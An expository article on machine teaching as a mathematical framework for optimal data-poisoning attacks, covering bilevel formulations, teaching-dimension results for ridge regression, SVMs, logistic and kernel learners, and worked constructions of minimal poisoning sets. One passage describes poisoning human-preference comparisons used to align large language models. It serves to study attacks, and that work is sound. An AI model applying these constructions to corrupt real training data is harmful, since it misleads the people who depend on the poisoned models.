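# Machine teaching as a framework for optimal training-set attacks

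## Why an attacker on training data can be seen as a teacher

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as the problem of finding an optimal training set, given a learning algorithm and a target model that the algorithm should learn. Zhu was thinking largely of education, where anyone who can write down how a student learns can, in principle, compute the best lesson for that student. An attacker faces the same problem. Someone who wants to corrupt a spam filter, and who can reach the emails it learns from but not its code, also has to find data that will lead a known algorithm to a chosen result. Security researchers call this data poisoning, or a training-set attack. Treating the attacker as a teacher turns the loose question of how someone might tamper with the data into an optimization problem, which researchers can solve at least for some fairly simple learners.

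### The learner as a function

A training set, written D, is a collection of examples. Each example usually pairs features x, such as the word counts of an email, with a label y, such as "spam" or a number. A model is a rule for predicting y from x. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine the rule. For a straight line through the origin, y = θx, the only parameter is the slope. A loss ℓ(x, y, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ predicts one example, for instance by the squared difference between prediction and label. A regularizer is a penalty on the parameters, usually on their size. Practitioners add it to keep the model from fitting the noise in a small data set.

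With these pieces Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write down a large family of learning algorithms in one line:

A(D) = the θ that minimizes Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the examples in D, and the regularization weight λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters toward zero. A stands for the whole learner, which takes a training set and returns a model. Bayesian learners, deep neural networks and psychologists' models of human students also fit this description, but with different learning procedures.

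This function is many-to-one. For example, a learner that fits a line through the origin by least squares gets slope 2 from the single example (1, 2) and from the single example (3, 6). It also gets slope 2 from the pair (1, 1) and (1, 3), although neither point lies on the line y = 2x. The set of all training sets that produce a given model is called the preimage of that model under A.

A learning algorithm A takes a training set D and produces a model A(D). Teaching starts from a target model θ* and looks for the best training set that would lead A to produce it. "Best" often means smallest (learning theorists call the size of the smallest such set the teaching dimension), but it can mean the set that minimizes some other measure. Zhu and colleagues also compare teaching to sending a coded message. The message is θ*, the learner is a decoder that the teacher cannot alter, and the training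 sets are the available code words.

Exact success is sometimes impossible or too expensive, so the general problem trades accuracy against cost:

minimize TeachingRisk(θ̂) + η · TeachingCost(D), subject to θ̂ = A(D)

Here θ̂ is the model the learner produces. Teaching risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with that model, for example by its squared distance from θ*. Teaching cost might count the examples, or the mental effort each one requires of a human student. The weight η sets the relative importance of the two. The teacher can instead minimize the cost while keeping the risk below some ε, or minimize the risk while keeping the cost within a fixed budget.

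The constraint makes the problem difficult. Unless the learner has a convenient formula, A(D) is itself the solution to a minimization, so the teacher's optimization contains the learner's. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. Even simple teaching problems can be NP-hard, according to Zhu and colleagues, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

### One example, two learners

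Suppose that the target is the line y = 2x, so that θ* is 2, and that the teacher may use only one example, at x = 1. Even in this smallest case, the label that the teacher should choose depends on A.

An ordinary least squares learner minimizes only (θ − y)². The minimum is at θ = y, so the teacher supplies the label 2, which puts the example on the target line.

Ridge regression is least squares with a regularizer. For a single example (1, y), it minimizes (θ − y)² + λθ², and setting the derivative to zero gives θ = y/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the learned slope is half the label, so the example (1, 2), which lies on the target line, produces slope 1. To obtain slope 2, the teacher has to supply the label 4, which is well above the line, to offset the shrinkage. Ordinary least squares would learn slope 4 from the same example.

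So the best data depend on the learner as well as on the truth. A teacher who may use only true labels can never teach this ridge learner the slope 2 exactly. If every example lies on y = 2x, the learned slope is 2S/(S + λ), where S is the sum of the squared x values, which is below 2 for any finite training set. Zhu and colleagues distinguish an honest teacher, who must label each x as the target model would, from a lying teacher, who may give any x any label. They remark that lying may raise ethical questions in education.

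Their formula gives a required label of 2x + 2λ/x for a general x. The second term corrects for shrinkage and gets smaller as x grows. At x = 10 with λ = 1, the label is 20.2, compared with a true value of 20. A teacher who wants the example to look natural therefore has some reason to choose a large x, though a point at x = 10 may itself look odd if all the other data lie near 1.

### From teacher to attacker

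A teacher who already has a model builds a training set for it because there is often no other way to deliver the model to the learner. A geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock cannot put the boundary between them directly into a student's mind, so the geologist chooses rock samples to show the student. An attacker is in a similar position. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, point out that an attacker usually cannot access an existing training database but may well be able to add to it, since web repositories and honeypots (decoy systems that attract intruders) collect malware samples for training.

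Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, describe a "direct mapping" between machine teaching and training-set attacks. The teacher becomes the attacker, the student becomes the victim's learning system, and the educational goal θ* becomes the model the attacker wants the victim to learn, such as a spam filter that lets certain advertisements through. The general problem doesn't require θ* to be true or useful to the learner, so the same mathematics applies to a hostile goal.

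Two further differences between an attacker and a teacher do change the problem. A teacher can usually start without any data, whereas the victim of an attack usually has some already. An attacker also generally has a reason to hide, while a teacher has none. Mei and Zhu (2015) note in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners* that more manipulation of the training data implies a higher risk of detection. The attacker's objective therefore penalizes the distance between the poisoned training set D and the clean data D0, whereas a teacher's would typically penalize the size of the teaching set. Mei and Zhu call the two parts of the attacker's objective attacker risk and attacker effort.

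Clean data can limit how much an attacker achieves by adding a single example. Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin by least squares, and the clean data consists of ten identical examples at (1, 1), so the clean slope is 1. The attacker wants a slope of 2. The example (1, 2) would be enough to teach this slope to a learner with no other data, but adding it to the clean data gives a slope of only 12/11, or about 1.09. A single added example at x = 1 produces a slope of 2 only if its label is 12. The attacker could instead raise each of the ten existing labels from 1 to 2. The first attack adds one conspicuous example and leaves the existing records unchanged, while the second makes ten modest changes, so which attack is smaller depends on how one measures effort.

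Training-set attacks tamper with a model before or during training. The better-known test-time attacks leave the model fixed and make a small change to one input, such as altering a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign so that an image classifier takes it for a yield sign. After a training-set attack, the test inputs can be entirely ordinary, because the training has corrupted the model. The attacker can also target a single input, by looking for a small change to D0 that makes the trained model label that one stop sign "yield". Zhu and colleagues consider training-set attacks harder to compute than test-time attacks, since a change to the data affects the model only through the learning algorithm. The distinction is now standard. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy of attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the American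 standards institute NIST, lists test-time attacks, which it calls evasion, separately from poisoning.

### How the two lines of work met

Research on poisoning began with particular learners. According to Biggio and colleagues, it had covered only simple anomaly detection methods before 2012. They attacked the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Their method starts with an example whose label has been flipped and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases the SVM's loss on a separate validation set. They tested it on telling two handwritten digits apart, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the classification error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent.

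That attack aims to make the classifier worse, without a particular target model. Mei and Zhu later described it as greedy because it changes one data point at a time, and they criticized earlier work on training-set attacks for mostly relying on heuristics and lacking a unifying framework. The criticism seems fair about the field as a whole but somewhat less so about this paper. Biggio and colleagues already posed their attack as an optimization under the condition that the SVM's solution stays optimal, which is close to the bilevel problem above. Their aim also fits the general formula if one defines the risk by the model's error on held-out data, which requires no θ*. But they did not state the problem in a form that carried over to other learners, goals and measures of the attacker's effort.

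The other line came from the theory of teaching. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, studied how to design training data for a learner that updates a prior belief by Bayes' rule. He proposed minimizing the sum of the learner's loss and the teacher's effort, and gave an approximate algorithm for the exponential family, a class of probability distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. He listed security among the reasons for studying the problem, because the teacher "may be an adversary" and optimal teaching would then quantify the adversary's power and limits.

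The 2013 paper also contains an example similar to the ridge one. Suppose that the learner is estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution and starts with a Gaussian prior. The average of the teacher's examples should then overshoot the target mean, in the direction away from the prior mean, to cancel the prior's effect. If the prior is centred on 0 and has the same variance as the data, and the teacher wants the learner to estimate a mean of 2 from a single example, Zhu's formula gives that example the value 4. This matches the ridge result because the ridge penalty affects the estimate in the same way as a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

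Zhu's 2015 paper presented machine teaching to a general audience of AI researchers as the inverse of machine learning. The slides of his talk end with a list of open problems that includes data poisoning attacks. He and Shike Mei, also at Wisconsin, had already begun to work on that problem. Their technical report on optimal training-set attacks is dated 16 November 2014 in the university's archive, and the work appeared at the AAAI conference in 2015. Earlier formulations of machine teaching had applied only to special learners, such as Zhu's Bayesian ones. Mei and Zhu stated the attack as a bilevel problem for any learner that itself solves an optimization problem, and showed how to compute attacks on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression, three of the most widely used methods of the time.

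Researchers still use this formulation. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) applies it to methods that adjust large language models according to people's judgments of which of two answers is better. The attacker wants to teach a target policy, meaning a rule for choosing responses, and looks for the smallest number of invented comparisons that will bring the learner within ε of it. This is the fixed-standard version of the teaching problem, with existing comparisons in place of D0. The work is theoretical, and here too some targets have no preimage. If the learner first estimates a reward from the comparisons and then maximizes it with no penalty for straying from its starting policy, the attacker can enforce only policies that always choose the same response in the same situation.

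Everything so far assumes that the attacker knows the learner. For an SVM or ridge regression, this means knowing the loss and the exact value of λ. Without λ, nobody could have calculated that the label should be 4. Zhu in 2013 and Mei and Zhu in 2015 both call this a strong assumption, and the later paper defends it as a starting point for understanding optimal attacks. Biggio and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data. They concede that this is generally unrealistic, but justify it because it yields a worst-case analysis. In all of these papers, the victim does not suspect an attack, and the learner runs its usual procedure on whatever data it receives.

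## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that fix a model

The simplest measure of a teacher's or attacker's effort is the number of examples used. Goldman and Kearns gave the usual definition of this measure in 1995 and called it the teaching dimension. Shinohara and Miyano had independently proposed the idea in 1991. Unlike least squares or an SVM, the learner in this early work never chooses between models that fit the data equally well.

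A version-space learner begins with a set of candidate models, called the hypothesis space. It eliminates every hypothesis that mislabels a training example and keeps the rest. A training set is a teaching set for a target model if only the target remains. The target's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set, or infinity if no finite teaching set exists. The teaching dimension of the hypothesis space is the largest teaching dimension among its hypotheses.

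Liu and Zhu (2016), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with thresholds on the integers from 1 to 10. The classifier with threshold θ gives x the label −1 if x is below θ and the label 1 otherwise, and θ can be any integer from 1 to 11. If the target is 9, the example (8, −1) rules out every threshold up to 8, and (9, 1) rules out 10 and 11. No single example rules out all of these, so the teaching dimension of this target is 2. The thresholds at the ends need only one example each, since (10, −1) leaves only 11 and (1, 1) leaves only 1. In larger hypothesis spaces, finding the smallest teaching set is hard because it amounts to a set-cover problem.

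The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is another measure of a hypothesis space. It is the size of the largest set of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way, and it governs how many randomly drawn examples a learner needs. For the thresholds it is 1, because any single point from 1 to 10 can get either label, but no threshold labels a lower point 1 and a higher point −1.

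According to Zhu and colleagues, the two dimensions have no general relationship, and either can be far larger than the other. Two small constructions show how this happens.

- Take n points and n + 1 hypotheses, of which n each mark a single point as positive and one marks none. The VC dimension is 1, because no hypothesis marks two points as positive. But a teacher who wants to convey the all-negative hypothesis has to show all n points, since each negative example strikes out only one rival.
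- Take all 2^m ways of labelling m points, and give each of them a private marker point that is positive under that labelling only. The VC dimension is m, and yet one example, the marker, is enough to teach any of them.

Goldman and Kearns proved that a finite space of |H| hypotheses with VC dimension v has a teaching dimension between v/log₂|H| and v + |H| − 2^v. The two constructions meet these bounds exactly, but the range is too wide to estimate the teaching dimension of a particular class closely.

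Teaching also takes far fewer examples than ordinary learning when the learner only needs to approximate the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a real number between 0 and 1 and the learner should get within 0.001 of it. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, this takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, or about 10 if the learner chooses its own queries and halves the remaining interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, close together and on either side of it.

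### Learners that choose one model

For exact teaching of a real-valued threshold, the teaching dimension is infinite for every target. After any finite training set, the version space is the whole interval between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one, which still contains infinitely many thresholds.

That answer seems wrong for the learners people use in practice. An SVM that tolerates no training errors puts its threshold halfway between the closest examples of opposite label. A teacher can make it return exactly θ* with two examples, a negative one just below θ* and a positive one the same distance above it. The version-space learner is unteachable here only because it has no rule for choosing among the hypotheses that fit the examples.

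Liu and Zhu write the teaching dimension as TD(θ*, A) and define it as the size of the smallest training set D for which A(D) contains only θ*. A(D) must exclude other models because some learners have several equally good solutions on some data. The classical teaching dimension is the special case in which A is the version-space learner.

The same construction works in d dimensions. If the target is a hyperplane, the teacher chooses two points that are mirror images across it, and the SVM's boundary is that hyperplane. The teaching dimension is therefore 2, whereas the VC dimension of hyperplanes in d dimensions is d + 1, or 1,001 with 1,000 features. The figure of 2 applies to the SVM and not to hyperplanes in general, since a version-space learner would again need infinitely many examples. For poisoning, this means that a large number of features, which makes a class hard to learn from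 random data, does not by itself hinder an attacker who designs the data.

### How the penalty determines the number

Liu and Zhu worked out TD(θ*, A) for ridge regression, SVMs and logistic regression, which they believe was the first time anyone had done so. Their learners minimize

Σ ℓ(xᵢ·θ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where x·θ, the score, is the sum of the features weighted by the parameters. The factor ½ is a convention that makes the formulas neater. Ridge regression carries the same factor on its squared loss, so λ means there what it meant in the earlier examples.

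The KKT conditions describe the solution of such a problem. Since the learner faces no constraints, they reduce to the requirement that the slope of the objective is zero at θ*, which one can write as a balance:

Σ gᵢxᵢ = λθ*

Here gᵢ is the pull of example i, meaning the rate at which its loss would fall if its score rose. At the learned model, the pull of the examples toward fitting them cancels the pull of the penalty toward zero. In ridge regression, an example's pull is its residual, y − x·θ*. For the SVM and logistic regression, the strength of the pull depends on the margin m = y(x·θ*), which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly. An SVM example pulls with strength 1 if its margin is below 1, 0 if it is above 1, and anything from 0 to 1 if it is exactly 1. A logistic regression example pulls with strength 1/(1 + eᵐ), which falls gradually as the margin grows.

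Two lower bounds on the number of examples follow from this balance.

The degree-of-freedom bound follows from requiring θ* to be the only solution. Suppose the penalty acts on only r of the d independent directions in parameter space. If the learner can move from θ* in a direction that changes neither the penalty nor any example's score, θ* is not the only solution. The examples therefore have to cover the remaining d − r directions. If the penalty is active at the target, one more example is necessary to counteract it. With the usual penalty on all parameters, r equals d and the bound is 1. With no penalty, r is 0 and the bound is d.

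To get the regularization-strength bound, multiply both sides of the balance by θ*:

Σ gᵢ(xᵢ·θ*) = λ‖θ*‖²

The examples' contributions must add up to the right-hand side, which is fixed. If no example can contribute more than c, the teacher needs at least λ‖θ*‖²/c examples, rounded up. Ridge regression has no such cap, because the teacher can make y as large as necessary. An SVM example contributes its strength times its margin. This product is at most 1, because the example's strength is zero once its margin exceeds 1.

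A logistic regression example supplies m/(1 + eᵐ). This is small if m is small, and small again if m is large, because by then the pull has faded. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 + eᵐ = m·eᵐ, whose solution is m ≈ 1.2785. At that point m/(1 + eᵐ) equals 1/eᵐ, or about 0.2785, and that is the cap. (Mathematicians write the number as W(1/e), where W is the Lambert function, the inverse of w·eʷ.)

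Liu and Zhu also constructed teaching sets whose sizes match the lower bounds, which establishes the teaching dimension exactly. In each set, all the examples lie along the direction of θ*, so their whole effect on the model is in that direction. For a nonzero target, the teaching dimension is 1 for ridge regression, ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ for the SVM and ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785⌉ for logistic regression, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. None of these values depends on the number of features. For the two classifiers, the count grows with the strength of the penalty and the length of the target parameter vector, and doubling that length multiplies the count by about four.

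### A worked example: the target (3, 4)

Take two features and the target θ* = (3, 4), for which ‖θ*‖² = 25.

For ridge regression, the construction is x = aθ* with label a‖θ*‖² + λ/a, for any nonzero a. With θ* = (3, 4), λ = 1 and a = 1, this gives the point (3, 4) with label 26, whereas θ* itself would give that point the label 25. A ridge learner with a single example returns yx/(λ + ‖x‖²), which here is (3, 4) times 26/26, or θ*.

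One example is enough only because the teacher can use any label. Suppose the victim's system accepts only labels from −5 to 5. An example with score s then supplies at most (5 − s)s, which is never more than 6.25, so the teacher needs at least 25/6.25 = 4 examples. Four copies of (0.3, 0.4) with label 5 are enough, since each has a residual of 2.5 and their pulls add up to (3, 4).

For the SVM, let λ = 0.1. Then λ‖θ*‖² = 2.5, and the teaching dimension is 3. The construction consists of three identical examples, each with label 1 and

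x = λθ*/3 = (0.1, 0.133…)

This can be checked by hand. The margin is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.133…, or about 0.83, which is below 1, so each example contributes fully to the gradient. The three contributions add up to (0.3, 0.4), which equals λθ*, so the optimality condition holds. The penalty makes the objective strictly convex, so θ* is the only solution.

Two examples would not be enough, because they can supply at most 2 of the necessary 2.5. Equivalently, n examples can produce an SVM parameter vector of length at most √(n/λ). For two examples that limit is √20, or about 4.47, which is less than the target's length of 5.

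Logistic regression with the same λ needs 9 examples, since 2.5/0.2785 ≈ 8.98. Each example is about (0.144, 0.192) with label 1. Its margin is about 1.2, close to the value at which a logistic example contributes the most toward the required 2.5.

### Adding a bias term

Most practical classifiers have, in addition to the weights w, a bias b, a number added to the score so that the boundary does not have to pass through the origin. The learner does not normally penalize b, so the examples must determine it, and this raises the degree-of-freedom bound to 2.

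Ridge regression with a bias has teaching dimension 2, or 1 if the target weights are all zero. For w* = (3, 4), b* = 0 and λ = 1, the point (3, 4) with label 26 and the point (0, 0) with label −1 form a teaching set. The residuals are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, as the optimal bias requires. The inputs multiplied by their residuals sum to (3, 4), which equals λw*, as the optimal weights require.

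For the two classifiers, the constructions use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, placed symmetrically about the boundary, so their size is always even. Liu and Zhu's lower bounds can be odd. With w* = (3, 4) and λ = 0.1, the lower bound is 3 for the SVM and 9 for logistic regression, while the constructions use 4 and 10 examples. The difference is never more than one. Liu and Zhu suspected that it was a technicality and left the exact minimum open.

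For the SVM, the larger number is correct. The bias is unpenalized, so the positive and negative examples must pull with equal total strength. Their combined strength must be at least λ‖w*‖², because an example that pulls has a margin of at most 1, so each label must contribute at least half of that. No example pulls with a strength above 1. With three examples, one label has only one example and contributes at most 1, so the combined strength is at most 2, which is less than the required 2.5. This argument doesn't settle the question for logistic regression, where the strength varies smoothly with the margin.

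The table collects the values that Liu and Zhu give, including those for a weaker goal, in which only the classifier's boundary matters.

| Learner | Exact parameters, no bias | Exact parameters, with bias | Boundary only, no bias | Boundary only, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| SVM | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉ | from ⌈λ‖w*‖²⌉ to 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/2⌉ | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | ⌈λ‖θ*‖²/0.2785⌉ | from ⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.2785⌉ to 2⌈λ‖w*‖²/0.557⌉ | 1 | 2 |

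### Exact parameters or only the boundary

In these formulas, a strong penalty raises the number of examples an attacker has to supply, but this protects a classifier only against an attacker who cares about the exact parameters. A linear classifier decides by the sign of the score, so multiplying all its parameters by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged. An attacker who wants only the decisions of (3, 4) can aim for any positive multiple of it, and will naturally pick a short one.

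In the SVM example, the multiple (1.8, 2.4) has squared length 9, so λ‖θ‖² is 0.9 and one training example, (0.18, 0.24) with label 1, is enough, where (3, 4) needs three. The resulting model labels every input as (3, 4) would. With a bias, teaching takes two examples, whatever the target and however strong the penalty.

If the model has no bias term, the attacker can teach the decision boundary without knowing λ. An SVM or logistic regression trained on a single positive example learns a weight vector that is a positive multiple of that example's features. Any point in the direction of θ* therefore produces that boundary, and λ affects only the length of the learned vector.

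The length does matter to a victim who uses more than the label. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability. For the input (1, 0), the model (3, 4) gives a score of 3 and a probability of about 95 percent. The model (0.9, 1.2), which one example can teach when λ = 0.1, gives the same input a score of 0.9 and a probability of about 71 percent. A spam filter that blocks only messages above 90 percent would block that input under the first model and let it through under the second. So the larger numbers in the table matter only if the attacker's goal depends on confidence as well as on the predicted class.

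### Which examples the teacher may use

All these constructions assume that the teacher can synthesize any input. Zhu and colleagues call this constructive teaching and contrast it with pool-based teaching, in which the teacher has to choose from a finite set of existing items, such as real photographs or documents. They consider pools because artificial items may look nonsensical to a human student. Some settings fall between the two. A teacher might crop or rotate real images, and a poisoner often alters existing records slightly.

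A pool can make exact teaching impossible. If the pool for the integer thresholds lacks the number 8, no training set can separate threshold 8 from threshold 9, so both have infinite teaching dimension. Liu and Zhu did not study pools.

Restrictions on the features can have the same effect. Suppose that the SVM above is a spam filter and its two features are word counts, which must be non-negative whole numbers. The example (0.1, 0.133…) is then not a possible email, and no other examples can teach (3, 4) exactly. A positive example that contains either word has a score of at least 3, which is too far past the margin to affect the parameters, and negative examples can only lower them. But the attacker can still achieve the practical goal of teaching the boundary with one ordinary message. A single positive example with counts (3, 4) gives the parameters (0.12, 0.16), which have the same direction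 as (3, 4) and therefore give the same boundary.

The repetition in the SVM and logistic constructions is a less serious weakness, because the teacher can avoid it. Three identical records look suspicious, and a victim who deletes duplicates would be left with one. The teacher can instead shift the copies at right angles to θ*, as long as the shifts sum to zero. For the target (3, 4), the points (0.14, 0.103…), (0.06, 0.163…) and (0.1, 0.133…) have the same margins and the same sum as three copies of the last, so they teach the same model.

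Labels are a further restriction, and here the learners differ. The earlier one-feature example showed that an honest teacher cannot teach ridge regression exactly. The balance extends this to any number of features and any nonzero target, because an honest example has no residual at θ* and so no pull against the penalty. The SVM and logistic constructions, by contrast, contain no false labels. Every positive example in them has a positive score under the target, and every negative example a negative one. An attacker who aims at these classifiers from scratch does not need to mislabel anything, so a victim who checks each label against the attacker's target would find no error. (Checking against the truth is different, of course, since the attacker's target may itself be false.)

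In *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the teacher needs two examples if it may give contradictory labels and infinitely many if it may not. The learner fits a real-valued threshold with the perceptron loss, which is zero for any correctly classified example, and has no regularization penalty. If the teacher presents the point θ* twice, with opposite labels, only the threshold θ* has zero loss on both. Without contradictory labels, the learner is in effect a version-space learner again, so its teaching dimension is infinite.

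### Kernel learners

The results so far concern linear models, but many targets are not linear in the original features. A kernel learner fits a linear model in a larger space of derived features, without computing those features explicitly. A polynomial kernel of degree k uses all products of k features, and a Gaussian kernel uses infinitely many derived features.

Kumar and colleagues studied the perceptron without a penalty in these spaces, with the decision boundary as the goal. The linear case already needs a number of examples proportional to d, as the degree-of-freedom bound would suggest. Their construction takes d − 1 vectors at right angles to θ* and to each other, adds the negative of their sum, and then adds θ* itself, all with label 1. For the target (3, 4) that gives (4, −3), (−4, 3) and (3, 4). A model that gets the first two right must score both at zero, which leaves only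 multiples of (3, 4), and the third example rules out the negative ones. (The all-zero vector also has zero loss, but defines no boundary.)

With a polynomial kernel, and under a mild condition on the target, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of derived features, (d + k − 1)!/(k!(d − 1)!). For d = 10 features and degree k = 3, there are 220 derived features. With a Gaussian kernel, exact teaching takes infinitely many examples. Kumar and colleagues therefore introduced an approximate teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples that brings the learner's expected loss within ε of the target's. Under smoothness assumptions about the data, they bounded it by d raised to a power of order log²(1/ε).

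Qian, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Teaching Dimension of Regularized Kernel Learners*, found that adding a regularization penalty lowers these numbers. For linear learners, the count falls from order d to 1. For polynomial kernels, it never exceeds the number of derived features and is strictly smaller for some targets. The Gaussian kernel still needs infinitely many examples for exact teaching, but the bound for approximate teaching falls to order 1/ε², which no longer grows with the number of features. In a small test with three features, a regularized learner needed one example, while an unregularized one needed three with the squared loss and five with the SVM's hinge loss.

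This is consistent with the formula ⌈λ‖θ*‖²⌉, in which more regularization means more examples. Adding a weak penalty removes the free directions, so about d examples are no longer needed. Strengthening the penalty further raises the number again because the learner becomes harder to move. In agreement with Liu and Zhu, the value of 1 that Qian and colleagues state for the hinge loss holds only if the regularization is weak enough. Their hinge-loss construction also lets labels be arbitrary real numbers, which is not allowed in an ordinary classification dataset. Qian and colleagues analysed the squared and hinge losses, while Kumar and colleagues analysed the perceptron loss, so part of the difference between their results may be due to the loss rather than the penalty.

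Their experiments with Gaussian kernels suggest that the number of examples needed depends heavily on the target. They compared a model's excess loss with that of models fitted to a small random part of the data. To get down to 20 percent of that reference level, a model needed 5 kernel components on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, but 149 on Sonar, a real dataset. On Adult, another real dataset, 400 components were not enough to reach even 40 percent. Teaching a model exactly takes at least as many examples as the model has components, so the values of 1 and 2 from the linear theory are a poor guide for complicated targets.

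### Learners that expect a teacher

The learners so far treat their data as ordinary data. Theorists have also studied learners designed on the assumption that a teacher chose the examples, and these often need fewer. Suppose a learner of the integer thresholds always picks the highest threshold consistent with its examples. The single example (9, 1) is then enough to teach the target 9, because it rules out 10 and 11 and leaves 9 as the highest. Zhu and colleagues describe two measures for such learners, preference-based teaching dimension and recursive teaching dimension.

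A teacher and learner could collude by agreeing on a code. If the i-th item stood for the i-th hypothesis, one example would always be enough, but no real learning would take place. In 1996, Goldman and Mathias proposed two conditions to exclude such collusion. The teaching set must be consistent with the target, and the learner must still arrive at the target if it receives further consistent examples.

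Much of the recent theory concerns the smallest teaching sets under this rule. No-clash teaching requires that, for any two hypotheses, the teaching set of at least one be inconsistent with the other. The resulting dimension is provably the lowest that the rule permits. Earlier work bounded it by a quadratic function of the VC dimension. Liu and Li (2026), in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, claim to prove that, for finite classes, it never exceeds the VC dimension itself. That would give it a simple relationship to the VC dimension, which the classical teaching dimension lacks. However, *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026), which appeared about seven months later, still presents the bound as a question. A similar conjecture, that the recursive teaching dimension grows at most linearly with the VC dimension, has partial support. *Efficient Algorithms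 for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) adds to that support with a bound for one family of classes defined on graphs.

*Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (2026) drops the assumption that learners make no mistakes and considers those that may misjudge whether a hypothesis fits an example. The teacher then looks for a set of examples that leads to an approximately correct hypothesis with high probability, and the paper gives an algorithm for computing that probability for any proposed set.

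The learner that expects a teacher is mostly irrelevant to poisoning, because a victim has no agreement with the attacker. But the rule against collusion raises the practical question of what happens to a teaching set when other data are added. Ridge regression violates the rule's consistency condition, since its teaching set contains a false label. An honest example has no residual at θ*, so adding one leaves the learned model unchanged. For instance, adding the point (3, 4) with its honest label 25 to the teaching example with label 26 gives (3, 4) times 51/51, exactly the target. Adding a second copy of the false example gives (3, 4) times 52/51, which overshoots. Liu and Zhu's statement that ridge regression also violates the other condition, because further consistent examples will generally change the model, is therefore too strong if "consistent" means consistent with the target. A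 ridge victim's clean data counteract an attack only to the extent that they are inconsistent with the model the attacker wants.

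## What the attacker wants and how the cost is measured

A teacher who starts with an empty training set can measure cost by counting examples. That measure is too coarse for an attacker who alters a victim's existing data, because it counts a small change to a record the same as a large one. Mei and Zhu instead describe an attack by its attack space, attacker risk and attacker effort, which a researcher can choose separately.

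The attack space is the set of training sets that the attacker is able to bring about. If the attacker can rewrite features but not labels, it contains every data set that has the original labels. If the attacker can add or remove at most B examples, it contains every D that differs from the clean data D0 by at most B examples. (Altering an example then uses up two of the B, since the old version disappears and a new one appears.)

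Attacker risk, R(θ̂), measures how far the learned model θ̂ is from what the attacker wants. For an attacker with a target model θ*, it can be the distance ‖θ̂ − θ*‖. It can also be all-or-nothing, with the value zero if the model meets some condition and infinity if it does not. Attacker effort, E(D, D0), measures how much the attacker changed the clean data, for example by the sum of the squared changes to all the features. The attacker's problem is then

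minimize R(θ̂) + η · E(D, D0), subject to θ̂ = A(D) and D in the attack space

where η is the price of effort. This is a bilevel problem, like the teaching problem it comes from, with the attacker's choice of data as the upper level and the learner's choice of a model as the lower level. If several models fit the poisoned data equally well, Mei and Zhu's version assumes that the learner returns the one the attacker likes best, whereas the teaching dimension requires the target to be the only solution. The two conventions agree for any learner that always has a single best model, such as ridge regression.

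### Three forms of the problem

The three forms that Zhu and colleagues give for the teaching problem carry over to attacks, where each answers a different question.

- Weighted sum: minimize R + η · E. What should an attacker do who trades success against discretion at a known rate?
- Least effort: minimize E, subject to R ≤ ε. How little does an attacker have to change to reach the goal?
- Budget: minimize R, subject to E ≤ B. How much can an attacker achieve with a limited amount of change?

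The weighted sum is convenient for computation, but it requires choosing η, and it is hard to say how much falsified data a given improvement in the model justifies. The least-effort form does not need η. It gives the minimum attack cost for a particular harm, which a defender would want to know. The budget form fits cases where the attacker's access has a known limit. For instance, *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (2020) lets the attacker add one data point of limited size to change one coefficient while disturbing the others as little as possible. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) starts with an attacker who can change at most k items, then finds how many items the attacker must change to succeed.

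The weighted sum of risk and effort can also express the other two forms. It becomes the least-effort form if the risk is zero when the attacker's goal is met and infinite otherwise. It becomes the budget form if the effort is zero within the budget and infinite beyond it. Mei and Zhu use both definitions.

### Toward a chosen model or away from the clean one

In a second paper on poisoning, Mei and Zhu distinguish "attractive" attacks, which pull the learner toward a target θ*, from "repulsive" ones, which push it as far as possible from the model it would have learned from clean data. Their example of an attractive attack reverses the apparent effect of a vaccine on some outcome and leaves every other coefficient nearly unchanged, to mislead an expert who reads the model. For a repulsive attack, the risk could be minus the distance between the poisoned and clean models, or the share of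 future inputs on which the two still agree. Attacks that simply maximize error have a similar aim. Most existing attacks on regression are of this kind, according to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026).

Only an attractive attack teaches a chosen target, because a repulsive attacker doesn't know which model will result until the problem is solved. The repulsive risk is also not convex. If the clean slope is −1, slopes of 0 and −2 are equally far from it and so equally good for the attacker, but their average is the clean slope, the worst possible result. A search that improves the attack step by step may therefore settle on either side. There may also be no best repulsive attack. If the attacker can write any number into the data and there is no penalty for effort, a more extreme slope is always available.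 By contrast, the risk of an attractive attack can't fall below zero, which it reaches at θ*.

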